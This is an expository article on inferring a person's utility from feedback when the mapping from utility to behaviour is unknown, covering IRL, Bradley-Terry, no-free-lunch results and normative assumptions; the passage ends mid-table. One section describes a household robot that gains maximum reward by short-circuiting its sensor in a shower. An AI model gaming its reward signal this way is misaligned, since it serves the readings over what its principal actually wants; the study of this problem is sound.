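# Learning a principal's utility from feedback when the feedback mapping is unknown

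## A utility, a feedback signal and the mapping between them

Reward learning is the part of machine learning that tries to infer what a person, the *principal*, wants from what they do or say. The principal has a *utility*, a function that gives each outcome a number for how good it is for them. No one can observe this function directly. The *learner*, which might be a recommender system, a household robot or the software that trains a chatbot, receives only feedback, such as purchases, the route a driver takes, an answer to "which of these two is better?", or a press of the off switch. The *feedback mapping* is everything in the principal that determines how their utility turns into feedback, including planning, habit, slips, biases and gaps in knowledge.

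Designers usually specify the mapping in advance, as a *behavioural model*, and have the learner solve for the utility. This works well enough to be useful. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) lists applications in robotics, Google Maps navigation and autonomous driving, and *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) mentions related methods used to train language models to follow instructions. But if the mapping is wrong, the learner can infer the wrong utility, and the designers may be unable to tell, because a wrong mapping and a wrong utility together can fit the observed behaviour as well as the right pair does.

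### One doughnut, three explanations

A commuter on the way home buys a doughnut from a shop just before a salad bar. They may like doughnuts best. They may prefer salad, both that morning and later that night, but have been tempted by the doughnut in front of them. Or they may have wanted salad but wrongly believed that the salad bar had closed.

All three explanations fit the same purchase, but each pairs a different utility with a different mapping. If taste explains it, the commuter prefers doughnuts to salad and acts on that preference. If temptation explains it, the commuter prefers salad, but not strongly enough to resist the doughnut. If a false belief explains it, the commuter may prefer salad by any margin, because they thought it was unavailable. The difference matters to an assistant program that has to help tomorrow. It should order doughnuts for a commuter who likes them best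 and salad for one who regrets giving in, while the misinformed commuter may only need to hear the opening hours.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, studied a similar case. Alice, a simulated character, takes the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe, passes near a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. Another branch of the same shop is closer to her starting point, so her walk is inefficient whichever food she prefers. Thirty-one people who were shown only her route mostly wrote explanations of the kinds above: she did not know the closer branch was open, she liked the further branch better, or she gave in to temptation as she passed. They gave false belief and preference as explanations more often than temptation.

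### States, actions and rewards

A purchase is one step in a longer walk, and the standard description of such a sequence is the *Markov decision process*, or MDP. It has five parts:

- a set of *states*, the situations that can arise (where the commuter stands, which shops are open);
- a set of *actions* (enter the shop, walk on, go home);
- a *transition function* $T(s'\mid s,a)$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
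- a *reward function* $R(s,a)$, the form that utility takes in a sequential problem: a number for how good it is to take action $a$ in state $s$;
- a *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which shrinks a reward that arrives $t$ steps from now to $\gamma^t$ times its size.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. In an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans give the example of a car, where the states are its possible locations and orientations, the actions are the control signals, and the transition function is the model of how the car moves.

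A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule that says which action to take in each state, or with what probability. The best policy is the one with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards. To compare single actions, researchers use the optimal action value $Q^*(s,a)$, the expected discounted sum from taking action $a$ now and acting optimally ever after:

$$Q^*(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')\Big].$$

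Suppose the commuter is outside the doughnut shop and has a discount factor of $\gamma=0.9$. A doughnut gives a reward of 7 immediately. The salad gives 10 two steps later, so walking on to it is worth $0.9^2\times 10=8.1$. Going straight home is worth 6, so the optimal policy is to walk on to the salad. With $\gamma=0.8$, the salad is worth only 6.4 and the doughnut becomes the optimal choice, although the reward for each food is unchanged. It is not obvious whether the commuter's greater impatience is part of what they value or part of how they act on it.

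Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a good policy. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) infers a reward function from behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) posed this problem for observed, optimal behaviour and found that many reward functions fit. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. They used a heuristic to choose a reward that distinguishes the observed policy as much as possible from other policies. The ambiguity about which reward is correct arises even when the learner knows that the principal plans perfectly, and an unknown mapping adds to it.

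*Preference learning* infers the utility from comparisons instead. The principal looks at two options, often two *trajectories* (complete sequences of states and actions), and picks the better one.

### The two standard mappings

People do not always take the best action, so a usable mapping has to leave room for error. The usual choice in IRL is the *Boltzmann-rational* principal, who takes each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value:

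$$P(a\mid s,R,\beta)=\frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta Q^*(s,a')}}.$$

The *rationality coefficient* $\beta$ sets how reliably the principal picks better actions. At $\beta=0$ the choice is random, and as $\beta$ grows without limit, the probability of choosing anything but the best actions approaches zero. For the commuter with values of 8.1, 7 and 6, $\beta=1$ gives a 69% chance of walking on to the salad bar, 23% of buying the doughnut and 8% of going home. At $\beta=3$ the chance is 96% for the salad bar and about 4% for the doughnut.

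These numbers also determine what a learner infers from a doughnut purchase. If it assumes $\beta=1$, a salad lover buys a doughnut almost a quarter of the time, so the purchase is weak evidence against a love of salad. At $\beta=5$ the same purchase has a probability of 0.4%, and the learner almost rules out a love of salad. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) proved in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that, in general, after a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed $\beta$ rises. They also note that earlier work tended either to leave $\beta$ out, which is equivalent to setting it to 1, or to fix it at a heuristic value.

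For comparisons the standard mapping is the *Bradley-Terry model*. Write $R(A)$ for the total reward of option $A$. The principal prefers $A$ to $B$ with probability

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{\beta R(A)}}{e^{\beta R(A)}+e^{\beta R(B)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,(R(A)-R(B))}}.$$

The right-hand side depends only on the difference in utility. A function that turns such a difference into a probability is a *link function*, and this one is the logistic function. If an evening with salad is worth 3 and an evening with a doughnut is worth 2, a principal with $\beta=1$ prefers the salad evening 73% of the time. Doubling either $\beta$ or the gap in utility raises the figure to 88%. Even in the simplest model, then, rescaling the utility can exactly offset a change in $\beta$, which is part of the mapping. A learner that sees 88 of 100 answers favour salad cannot tell whether the gap is 2 and the principal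 answers with $\beta=1$, or the gap is 1 and the principal answers more reliably, with $\beta=2$.

### Feedback as a choice from a set of options

The two formulas look alike because Bradley-Terry is Boltzmann choice between two options. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, extended the pattern to most other kinds of feedback. Their recipe needs two ingredients. One is the set of options $\mathcal{C}$ from which the principal chose, which may be implicit. The other is a *grounding function* $\psi$, which translates each option into a trajectory, because a push or a button press has no reward of its own. The principal then picks option $c$ with probability

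$$P(c\mid R,\mathcal{C})=\frac{e^{\beta R(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c'\in\mathcal{C}}e^{\beta R(\psi(c'))}}.$$

| Feedback | Options | Trajectory that each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories on display | The trajectory itself |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the principal could have shown | The trajectory itself |
| Correction, such as a push on a robot arm | Every push the principal could have given | The robot's original trajectory, bent smoothly through the new point, with the same start and end |
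| Stop command | Press "off", or do nothing | Off: the trajectory so far, then standing still. Nothing: the original trajectory to its end |

For a perfectly reliable principal, the formula reduces to a list of inequalities requiring the chosen option to be at least as good as every alternative. Jeon and colleagues use the example of a robot crossing a room with a rug. If the principal prefers a path around the rug to a path over it, that choice rules out every utility on which walking on the rug is good. If both paths end at the goal, the comparison gives no information about the goal, but a demonstration of the path around the rug does, because the alternatives to a demonstration include trajectories that never reach the goal.

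The evidence in an act depends on what else the principal could have done, which the learner often has to guess. Jeon and colleagues model a stop command as a choice between stopping and carrying on. Ghosal and colleagues model it as a choice among all the moments at which the robot could have stopped, so a press at step five is also evidence that stopping there is better than stopping at step four or step six. Ghosal and colleagues also model demonstrations differently from the table. When chance affects what happens next, the principal cannot choose a whole trajectory in advance, so they treat a demonstration as a series of Boltzmann choices, one per step. Each version is reasonable, but they can lead to different conclusions from the same data.

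Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a learner may infer the reward badly if it guesses the implicit set wrongly. The misinformed commuter, for example, thought the only options were a doughnut or nothing, so buying the doughnut is no evidence about salad. A learner that includes salad in the set will treat the purchase as evidence that the commuter prefers the doughnut to salad.

Temptation is harder to fit into the scheme. The tempted commuter knew that both foods were in view. Boltzmann choice between two options picks the better one with probability at least 1/2 for any non-negative $\beta$. Someone who prefers salad but chooses the doughnut four evenings out of five is therefore not Boltzmann-rational at any such $\beta$, and a learner restricted to that mapping must conclude that they prefer doughnuts.

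### Inferring both unknowns at once

To treat the mapping as unknown, the learner needs a way to write it down. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, represent it as a *planner* $p$, a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. All of the principal's rationality, noise and bias sits inside $p$. A pair $(p,R)$ is compatible with an observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R)=\pi$. With data $D$, Bayes' rule gives a joint posterior, a probability for each combination of utility and planner:

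$$P(R,p\mid D)\;\propto\;P(D\mid R,p)\,P(R,p),\qquad P(R\mid D)=\sum_{p}P(R,p\mid D).$$

A learner that fixes one planner $p_0$ in advance computes something narrower:

$$P(R\mid D,p_0)\;\propto\;P(D\mid R,p_0)\,P(R).$$

This is still the usual form of Bayesian IRL. Bajgar and colleagues, for instance, model behaviour as Boltzmann choice and compute a full posterior over reward functions.

Invented numbers for the commuter illustrate the difference. There are two candidate utilities, one that ranks doughnuts first and one that ranks salad first, each with a prior probability of 50%. There are also three candidate planners, independent of the utility.

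| Planner | Prior | Chance of a doughnut if doughnuts rank first | Chance of a doughnut if salad ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts on taste, with occasional slips | 60% | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Gives in to whatever is near | 20% | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Believes the salad bar is shut | 20% | 0.9 | 0.9 |

After one doughnut, a learner that has fixed the top planner is 90% sure that the commuter ranks doughnuts first, while the joint posterior gives 69%. After five doughnuts in a row, the fixed learner is 99.998% sure and the joint posterior gives only 76%. More doughnuts can't raise the joint posterior above 83%, because a salad lover who thinks the bar is shut would choose doughnuts with exactly the same probability. The fixed learner has ruled out that explanation, so it grows more confident without having better grounds.

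The joint posterior also captures how the two unknowns are correlated. Suppose that after the fifth doughnut the learner finds out that the commuter knew the opening hours all along. It can then rule out the bottom row, which raises its confidence in doughnuts from 76% to 88%. A learner with a single fixed planner can't make this update because it has no other planners to rule out.

Evans and colleagues carried out this kind of joint inference over utility, beliefs, noise and hyperbolic discounting, a form of temptation. A hyperbolic discounter takes \$100 now over \$110 tomorrow, yet prefers \$110 in 31 days to \$100 in 30, and so makes plans that they later abandon. Given three walks, two of which ended at a doughnut shop and one at the vegetarian cafe, the model assigned a probability of only 0.59 to a preference for the cafe, but 54% of the 50 people who judged the same walks also inferred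 that preference. A version without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the visit to the cafe as noise.

Treating $\beta$ as unknown while fixing everything else does not solve the problem. Steinhardt and Evans simulated a learner watching someone who has nine days to finish a tedious task and waits until the last day. One model assumed the person was optimal apart from an unknown amount of noise. After six days of delay, it assigned very high probability to the person not caring about the task. When the person finished on the ninth day, the model explained the whole sequence as heavy noise, and its estimate of how much they cared jumped back to roughly its starting value. A model that allowed for possible hyperbolic discounting never assigned high probability to the person not caring. The noise-only model was *misspecified*, meaning that its account of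 behaviour differed from the true mapping, and adjusting $\beta$ could not correct this.

The mapping may also change while the learner is collecting feedback. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe someone who tries a range of film genres before discovering that they enjoy thrillers most. A recommender that treats the early choices as near-optimal will wrongly infer that the person prefers genres they were only trying out.

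Computing the joint posterior requires a prior over planners. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the probability of a policy given a reward function, $P(\pi\mid R)=\sum_p P(\pi\mid R,p)\,P(p)$, is undefined without $P(p)$. They also prove that behaviour, even combined with a preference for simple explanations, cannot replace an assumption about the planner. The 83% ceiling for the commuter came from the 20% in the bottom row of the table. If that entry had been 50%, the ceiling would have been 67%, even with the same doughnut observations.

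## Why behaviour alone does not separate utility from the mapping

The learner could not have determined which prior over the commuter's planners was right, however many doughnuts it observed. Armstrong and Mindermann generalize this, showing that a person's utility doesn't follow even from everything a learner could observe by watching them.

A planner $p$ and a reward function $R$ represent the person. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the planner turns $R$ into a policy $\pi=p(R)$ that gives one action for each state. The learner already knows $\pi$ completely, so more observation would add nothing. Its remaining task is to decompose $\pi$ into a planner and a reward function.

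### Every reward function fits some planner

Any reward function $R$ is compatible with everything a person does, because a planner $p_\pi$ that outputs the person's policy $\pi$ whatever reward it receives satisfies $p_\pi(R)=\pi$. Armstrong and Mindermann, who call this proof trivial, add that any planner that can produce $\pi$ produces it from some reward function. Complete knowledge of the policy therefore rules out no reward functions, and rules out only the planners that could never output that policy.

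Suppose a commuter makes one choice, between a doughnut and a salad, and there are two candidate utilities. Under $R_D$ the doughnut is worth 1 and the salad −1, and under $R_S$ these values are swapped. A planner maps each utility to a choice, so only four planners exist.

| Planner | Choice under $R_D$ | Choice under $R_S$ | Utilities that fit a doughnut purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the better food | Doughnut | Salad | $R_D$ |
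| Picks the worse food | Salad | Doughnut | $R_S$ |
| Always buys a doughnut | Doughnut | Doughnut | Both |
| Always buys a salad | Salad | Salad | Neither |

The commuter buys a doughnut. Four planner-utility pairs are consistent with this purchase, two for each utility, so a learner that began with equal weight on all planners and both utilities still gives each utility a probability of 50%. The same happens in larger problems if the learner gives equal weight to every function from rewards to policies. For each reward, the same fraction of planners produces the observed policy, so the posterior over rewards equals the prior. The commuter's doughnut purchases were informative in the earlier example only because none of its three planners made a salad lover more likely than a doughnut lover to buy a doughnut.

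Ng and Russell found a milder ambiguity in optimal behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann, drawing on Amin and Singh, explain that a learner can resolve it by watching an optimal person in enough environments, except for a harmless added constant or positive rescaling. More environments don't resolve the ambiguity caused by an unknown planner, because a planner that ignores the reward can reproduce a person's behaviour in any number of them. A person's policy alone therefore doesn't establish what they would want done, which Armstrong and Mindermann see as a case of David Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is.

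### At least half of the worst possible loss

A second theorem limits how well a learner can do by acting cautiously when it can't identify the utility. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues proved it for learners with unreliable reward sensors in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), and Armstrong and Mindermann apply it to unknown planners.

Suppose the learner follows a policy $\sigma$ on the person's behalf. Write $V_R^{\sigma}$ for the expected total reward that $\sigma$ collects when the true reward is $R$, and $V_R^*$ for the most that any policy could collect. The regret is the difference:

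$$\mathrm{Reg}(\sigma,R)=V_R^*-V_R^{\sigma}.$$

The theorem is that, for every $\sigma$,

$$\max_{R}\mathrm{Reg}(\sigma,R)\;\ge\;\tfrac12\,\max_{\sigma',R}\mathrm{Reg}(\sigma',R).$$

With rewards that run from −1 to 1 the proof is short. Let $R'$ be a reward function under which the largest possible regret occurs, and let $M$ and $m$ be the highest and lowest totals that any policy collects under $R'$. The largest possible regret is then $M-m$. Now reverse the sign of every reward. Each policy's total also reverses its sign, so the best total under $-R'$ is $-m$. If the learner's policy collects $v$ under $R'$, it collects $-v$ under $-R'$, and

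$$\mathrm{Reg}(\sigma,R')=M-v,\qquad \mathrm{Reg}(\sigma,-R')=-m-(-v)=v-m.$$

The two regrets add up to $M-m$, so at least one of them is $(M-m)/2$ or more. The first theorem shows that both $R'$ and $-R'$ fit the person's behaviour, so the learner can't rule out whichever gives it the larger regret.

In the two-food case, the largest possible regret is 2, the loss from serving salad to someone with utility $R_D$ or a doughnut to someone with utility $R_S$. A learner that serves salad with probability $q$ has an expected regret of $2q$ under $R_D$ and $2(1-q)$ under $R_S$. If it always serves the same food, its worst-case expected regret is 2. Choosing by a fair coin toss lowers this to 1, which equals the limit in the theorem, and the learner can do that without observing the commuter at all.

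### Why simplicity favours the wrong pairs

Such results, known as *no-free-lunch theorems*, are common in machine learning and do not usually worry researchers. If every pattern is equally likely, no method can predict the next item in a sequence, but in practice a preference for simple patterns works well. The obvious hope here is that the true planner and reward are simpler as a pair than the contrived alternatives.

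Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the object. They construct three planner-reward pairs that can reproduce any policy but that nobody would accept as an account of a person. The first uses the planner $p_\pi$ from above, which they call indifferent. The second combines a reward $R_\pi$ copied from the policy with an *action-rational* planner $p_g$ (their word is "greedy"), which picks whichever action has the highest immediate reward. The third is $(-p_g, -R_\pi)$, where the minus sign before a planner means that it receives the negated reward, so $-p(R)=p(-R)$.

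| Pair | How a program builds it from $\pi$ | Account of the person | Advice to an assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(p_\pi,\,0)$ | Output $\pi$ for any reward; make every reward 0 | Cares about nothing | Anything will do |
| $(p_g,\,R_\pi)$ | Pick the highest reward; give 1 to the action that $\pi$ takes and 0 to the rest | Never makes a mistake | Copy the person exactly |
| $(-p_g,\,-R_\pi)$ | Pick the lowest reward; give −1 to the action that $\pi$ takes and 0 to the rest | Always makes a mistake | Do anything that the person would not do |

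The argument that these pairs are simple starts with the shortest program for any compatible pair $(p,R)$, including the true one. Adding an instruction that applies $p$ to $R$ produces $\pi$, and the few lines in the table then turn $\pi$ into a new planner and reward. These additions are tiny in an ordinary programming language. Picking the highest reward takes a loop and a comparison, and $R_\pi$ takes one test of whether an action matches the policy. If the true pair needs a billion bits and the additions take 500, each degenerate pair needs at most a billion plus 500 bits. It may need far fewer, since the program for $\pi$ need not contain anything about what the person wants.

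The sign flip adds even less complexity. If $(p,R)$ fits the policy, so does $(-p,-R)$, because the two minus signs cancel: $-p(-R)=p(R)=\pi$. A program can turn either pair into the other with two negations, so neither can be much simpler than the other. For example, a description of someone who wants pleasant evenings and pursues them with ordinary human clumsiness is nearly the same length as a description of someone who wants miserable evenings and systematically fails to get them.

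Other measures of simplicity also do little to separate utility from the mapping. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the indifferent pair stays near the minimum when the measure also counts running time, and that the other two do so if planners may read the source code of a reward function. Penalising only complicated rewards favours $(p_\pi,0)$, whose reward is as simple as possible, while penalising only complicated planners favours the two pairs built on $p_g$. If the planner and the reward must be about equally complex, a program could still use the indifferent pair in some states and the action-rational pair in the others.

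### Which parts are proved

The first theorem and the regret bound assume only that the set of planners contains every function from rewards to policies and that the set of rewards contains the negative of each member. The results on simplicity need more conditions because program length depends on the programming language, and one could design a language in which the true pair has a one-character name. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their formal propositions to "$c$-reasonable" languages, in which none of the conversions above adds more than $c$ bits. In such a language, the three degenerate pairs lie within $c$ bits of the simplest compatible pair, and $(-p,-R)$ lies within $c$ bits of $(p,R)$. They acknowledge that what counts as a reasonably small $c$ is a matter of judgement.

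A bound of $c$ bits can still allow a large difference in probability. A standard simplicity prior halves the probability of a hypothesis for each extra bit, so a gap of ten bits gives odds of 1,024 to 1. The propositions therefore leave room for a prior that clearly favours $R$ over $-R$. But they do not determine which of the two it would favour, and the answer can change with the language, since a routine that minimises a function is about as long as one that maximises it. Observation cannot correct a prior that favours the wrong one, because both pairs predict the same actions.

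Armstrong and Mindermann also want a stronger claim, that the reasonable pair is considerably *more* complex than the degenerate ones. This is only a conjecture. By "reasonable" they mean compatible with human judgements about rationality, which nobody has formalised, and a formal definition would nearly solve the original problem. Their arguments for the conjecture are of uneven strength:

- A reasonable pair contains precise information about every bias. In the experiments they cite on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what those people would pay for goods, and a full account must say by how much and for which goods. But a short program can generate a great many numbers, so a wealth of detail does not by itself imply a long program.
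- Judgements of rationality vary in ways that the policy does not settle. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently in one of the studies they cite. In another, people disagreed about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between lotteries, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. This is better evidence, because someone has to choose between the judgements and the choice takes up extra bits.
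- Thousands of years of work on human rationality have not produced a simple recipe for getting from behaviour to values. Armstrong and Mindermann call this indicative, and not a proof.

The conjecture may be wrong, because the shortest program that predicts a person may represent what they want and then plan how to get it. The true pair would then be about as short as any other. But the formal propositions would still hold, and the degenerate pairs would be about as short as the true one.

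A more sweeping objection is that the argument proves too much, since a physicist could also negate every quantity in a theory and then negate the results, yet Occam's razor is good enough for physics. The difference is in how the theories are used. Two physical theories that make identical predictions are equally useful to an engineer, whereas an assistant that optimises $-R$ does the opposite of one that optimises $R$. Simplicity can therefore help predict what people will do without showing which reward to optimise. Armstrong makes this distinction himself in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, where he writes that we attribute preferences to people to satisfy them, not to predict them better.

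### The same problem with a faulty reward sensor

In the original theorem by Everitt and colleagues, the learner receives a reward signal directly instead of watching a person, but something may have altered the signal on the way. Their example is a household robot that discovers it can get the maximum reading by standing in the shower, which short-circuits its sensor. Formally, each state $s$ has a true reward $\dot R(s)$ between 0 and 1 and a *corruption function* $C_s$, and the robot sees only $\hat R(s)=C_s(\dot R(s))$.

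If any corruption function is possible, no strategy can guarantee low regret. Replacing $\dot R$ with $1-\dot R$ and $C_s(x)$ with $C_s(1-x)$ leaves the robot's readings unchanged but makes good states bad and bad states good. Over $t$ steps, the robot's true rewards in the original and altered worlds add up to $t$, so the bound of half the maximum regret follows as before. A robot that leaves the shower to bake cakes is no safer, since the cake reading might be the corrupt one. The corruption function has the same role here as the planner does for behaviour, because each is an unrestricted function between the utility and the data.

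Everitt and colleagues then asked which assumptions would make learning possible, and showed that one plausible set is too weak. They assumed that only a few states are corrupt, that the learner can reach any state and stay there, and that high rewards are common. Under these assumptions, a Bayesian learner that tries to maximise the *true* reward can still do almost as badly as possible. With six states, two of them possibly corrupt, the learner visits all six and settles on the one that looks best. In another world with identical readings, that state's true reward is 1/6 and the state with the lowest reading has a true reward of 1, so the learner loses 5/6 of a point at every step for ever.

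Different data can help where extra assumptions did not. Suppose the learner can check the value of one state from several other states, at most $q$ of which give corrupt readings. A majority vote over more than $2q$ of these states is then always right, so three are enough if at most one gives corrupt readings. A single state whose readings the designers know to be sound also works.

The vote works because a short-circuited shower affects only what the robot sees from the shower. It can fail when a person is asked about the same outcome on many occasions, because the same bias can affect most of their answers. Everitt and colleagues note that learning from an irrational supervisor probably requires different assumptions, and that without any assumption a learner can't tell a world with no corruption from one where all the corruption is consistent.

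### Why modelling mistakes is the hard part

Paul Christiano, in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2018), reached a similar conclusion without a theorem. He imagined a learner with unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The learner must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He called this the easy version of the problem because real learners have neither, but he still considered it wide open.

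Christiano argued that a perfect predictor of a person can imitate them but do no better. To do better, an assistant has to discard the person's mistakes and keep the rest of their behaviour, and its error model determines which parts count as mistakes. He wrote, "The error model isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair." Ordinary training does not determine which error model is right, because it rewards accurate prediction, and two error models can predict the same behaviour equally well while disagreeing about which parts are mistakes. He also did not expect a principled definition of what the brain optimises to help, because the most likely answer is reproductive success, which nobody wants an assistant to pursue.

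In an example from Steinhardt and Evans, a person does 99 days of boring work to reach an important goal on day 100. A learner that models the person as enjoying boring work predicts 99% of the days correctly. A learner that has the right goal, but makes small errors about how the work leads to it, may score lower. More varied data would eventually expose the first learner's error, for instance if the person took a shortcut as soon as one appeared.

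The second case is harder. Bob, a long-term smoker, would go on smoking even if a universally effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the health effects or expects to relapse. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour well across a wide range of hypothetical situations, so observing him in new situations doesn't refute it. Yet most people would not want an assistant to offer him cigarettes at random moments. The theory resembles $(p_g,R_\pi)$, the pair that treats everything a person does as what they want, but it is less contrived, because a learner only has to believe that persistent behaviour reveals values to arrive at it.

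Reward learning can still work in narrow tasks. Christiano expects a simple model of human error to be good enough for driving from one place to another, where people behave roughly rationally, but not for designing a city or running a company.

### Restricting the planners and discounting the worst case

No practical method considers every possible planner. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) describes two research traditions, one in machine learning and one in economics, that both assume people maximise a reward or utility. Abdel Sadek and colleagues relax this assumption by letting the person learn over time, but they still assume either that the person's average regret approaches zero (a *no-regret* learner) or that their behaviour converges to a Boltzmann policy. They prove guarantees for some methods in these settings and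 show that in other cases no guarantee is possible. The no-free-lunch theorem therefore does not rule out reward learning in general, but it does mean that any guarantee depends on restricting the possible planners, and the restriction has to come from somewhere other than the behaviour.

The worst case may also be very unlikely. In the two-food example, suppose the learner thinks the commuter has a 95% chance of picking the better food and a 5% chance of picking the worse one, and gives the two utilities equal weight. After one doughnut purchase it is 95% sure of $R_D$. Serving doughnuts then has an expected regret of 0.1, far below the guaranteed worst case of 1. This seems to me the right answer to anyone who thinks the theorem predicts disaster, since hardly anyone believes that people reliably choose what they hate. The answer is weaker for the smoker and the tempted commuter, because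 the rival planners are both believable and the learner's odds between them do not change from the prior.

Another approach is to collect a different kind of data. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) restates both no-free-lunch results and concludes that methods based only on behaviour inevitably rely on strong assumptions. It points to work that first observes people in tasks where the reward is known and uses these observations to estimate how they plan. If the experimenter pays for pressing a red button and the commuter presses it, that is evidence against the planner that picks the worse option. Applying the estimate to other tasks still requires assuming that the commuter plans the same way about food, and the experimenter has to know that the commuter wanted the money. In one of the studies the paper describes, Milliken and Hollinger estimated people's driving skill from the knowledge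 that hitting obstacles is undesirable. That is hard to dispute, but it is knowledge about values that the researchers did not get from watching the drivers.

### Normative assumptions

People constantly attribute desires and mistakes to each other, and they often agree. In his essay *Normative assumptions* (2017), Armstrong observes that almost everyone regards anchoring as a bias rather than a human value, and that such judgements often seem to have predictive power. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this agreement is compatible with the theorem. The theorem also applies to human observers, so if they agree, they must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone.

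*Normative assumptions* are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They let a learner choose between pairs of utility and mapping that predict the same behaviour. The learner can build an assumption into its prior or apply it as an extra update when it sees a particular event, and the result is the same. One such assumption is that people usually prefer the option they choose. Another, which Steinhardt and Evans mention, is that choices made after long reflection are closer to a person's true values.

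Researchers often make such assumptions without noticing. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed et al., 2026) examined 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most do not define values and use preferences as a stand-in. It argues that the field has largely adopted the economists' idea that behaviour reveals what people value, without considering alternatives.

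Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker game to illustrate one possible source of better assumptions, the program that an agent runs. Alice holds a very strong hand that only one unlikely pair of cards would beat, but Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win a large pot, and have judged from his confidence that she will probably lose. In this hand the two utilities are exact negatives of each other, and both lead to a call. In the first case, her program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half, while in the second it estimates that chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. Someone who could read the program could tell which one she runs, provided that a variable labelled "chance of winning" really represents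 that. The variables in a human brain have no labels, and deciding what they represent requires further assumptions.

Feelings are an easier source of normative assumptions, and Armstrong's essay proposes using regret. Shame is a similar feeling and makes a good test. Suppose the learner assumes that people show shame after 40% of their mistakes and 10% of their good choices, and then sees shame after ten of 100 choices. Without the assumption, shame is just more behaviour, which every degenerate pair can include in its policy. Even this crude assumption lets the learner distinguish between pairs that unlimited observation alone could not separate. The observations now favour a pair that counts exactly those ten choices as mistakes by a factor of about a million over the pairs in which the person never errs. They favour it far more strongly over the sign-flipped pair, in which all 100 choices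 are mistakes and shame should have been common.

An assumption about the mapping can also badly mislead the learner. Suppose the commuter buys a doughnut on five evenings and each time hides the bag before reaching home. They may prefer salad and be ashamed of giving in, or they may prefer doughnuts and have a partner who disapproves. If both explanations predict the hidden bag equally well and start with equal weight, the behaviour leaves the learner at 50%. If the learner instead assumes that hiding the bag signals shame, and this multiplies the odds for salad by four each evening, it is 99.9% sure of salad after five evenings. If the partner's disapproval is the real cause, the learner has become nearly certain of the wrong utility, and nothing in the commuter's behaviour will reveal the error. The same assumption also fails for a commuter who buys doughnuts because they are misinformed.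 They feel no shame, so the learner keeps giving them doughnuts indefinitely.

Counting only the shame that people feel in private would handle the case of the disapproving partner, but not the case of someone raised to feel guilty about every pleasure, who feels guilty even when alone. That guilt could be part of what they value or a distortion in how they judge themselves, and these are again two pairs of utility and mapping that predict the same behaviour.

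## What an assumed mapping determines, and which errors in it are harmless

When designers assume a mapping, several reward functions may still fit the behaviour, and the mapping may be wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much each problem matters for the behavioural models that most IRL methods use.

They treat a behavioural model as a function $f$ that takes a reward function and returns a policy. This is a planner, as before, but each $f$ also contains a fixed transition function and discount factor, so a learner that is wrong about either has the wrong model. Two rewards are indistinguishable under $f$ if $f(R_1)=f(R_2)$, and the *ambiguity* of $f$ is its division of all reward functions into sets of indistinguishable rewards. If $f$ is right, unlimited data lets the learner find the set that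 contains the true reward, but not the true reward within that set.

An assistant that only needs an optimal policy can use any reward in the set if all of the rewards have the same optimal policies. Whether the ambiguity is a problem therefore depends on what the learner will do with the reward.

### Two ways to change a reward without changing behaviour

From here on, a reward $R(s,a,s')$ may depend on the state $s'$ that follows the action. *Potential shaping* picks any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each state, and adds the following amount to the reward for every move from a state $s$ to a state $s'$:

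$$\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

The added terms cancel along any path, because the amount $\gamma\Phi(s')$ that the principal gains on entering a state has the same present value as the amount they lose on leaving it. Only $-\Phi(s_0)$ is left, where $s_0$ is the starting state. Every path from the same start therefore changes in value by the same amount, so no choice changes.

The commuter is again outside the doughnut shop, two steps from the salad, with a discount factor of 0.9. Setting $\Phi=10$ at the salad bar and 0 elsewhere turns the reward $R_{\text{eat}}$ into $R_{\text{arrive}}$.

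| Event | $R_{\text{eat}}$ | $R_{\text{arrive}}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Buy a doughnut | 7 | 7 |
| Go straight home | 6 | 6 |
| Arrive at the salad bar | 0 | 9 |
| Eat the salad | 10 | 0 |
| Leave the salad bar without eating | 0 | −10 |

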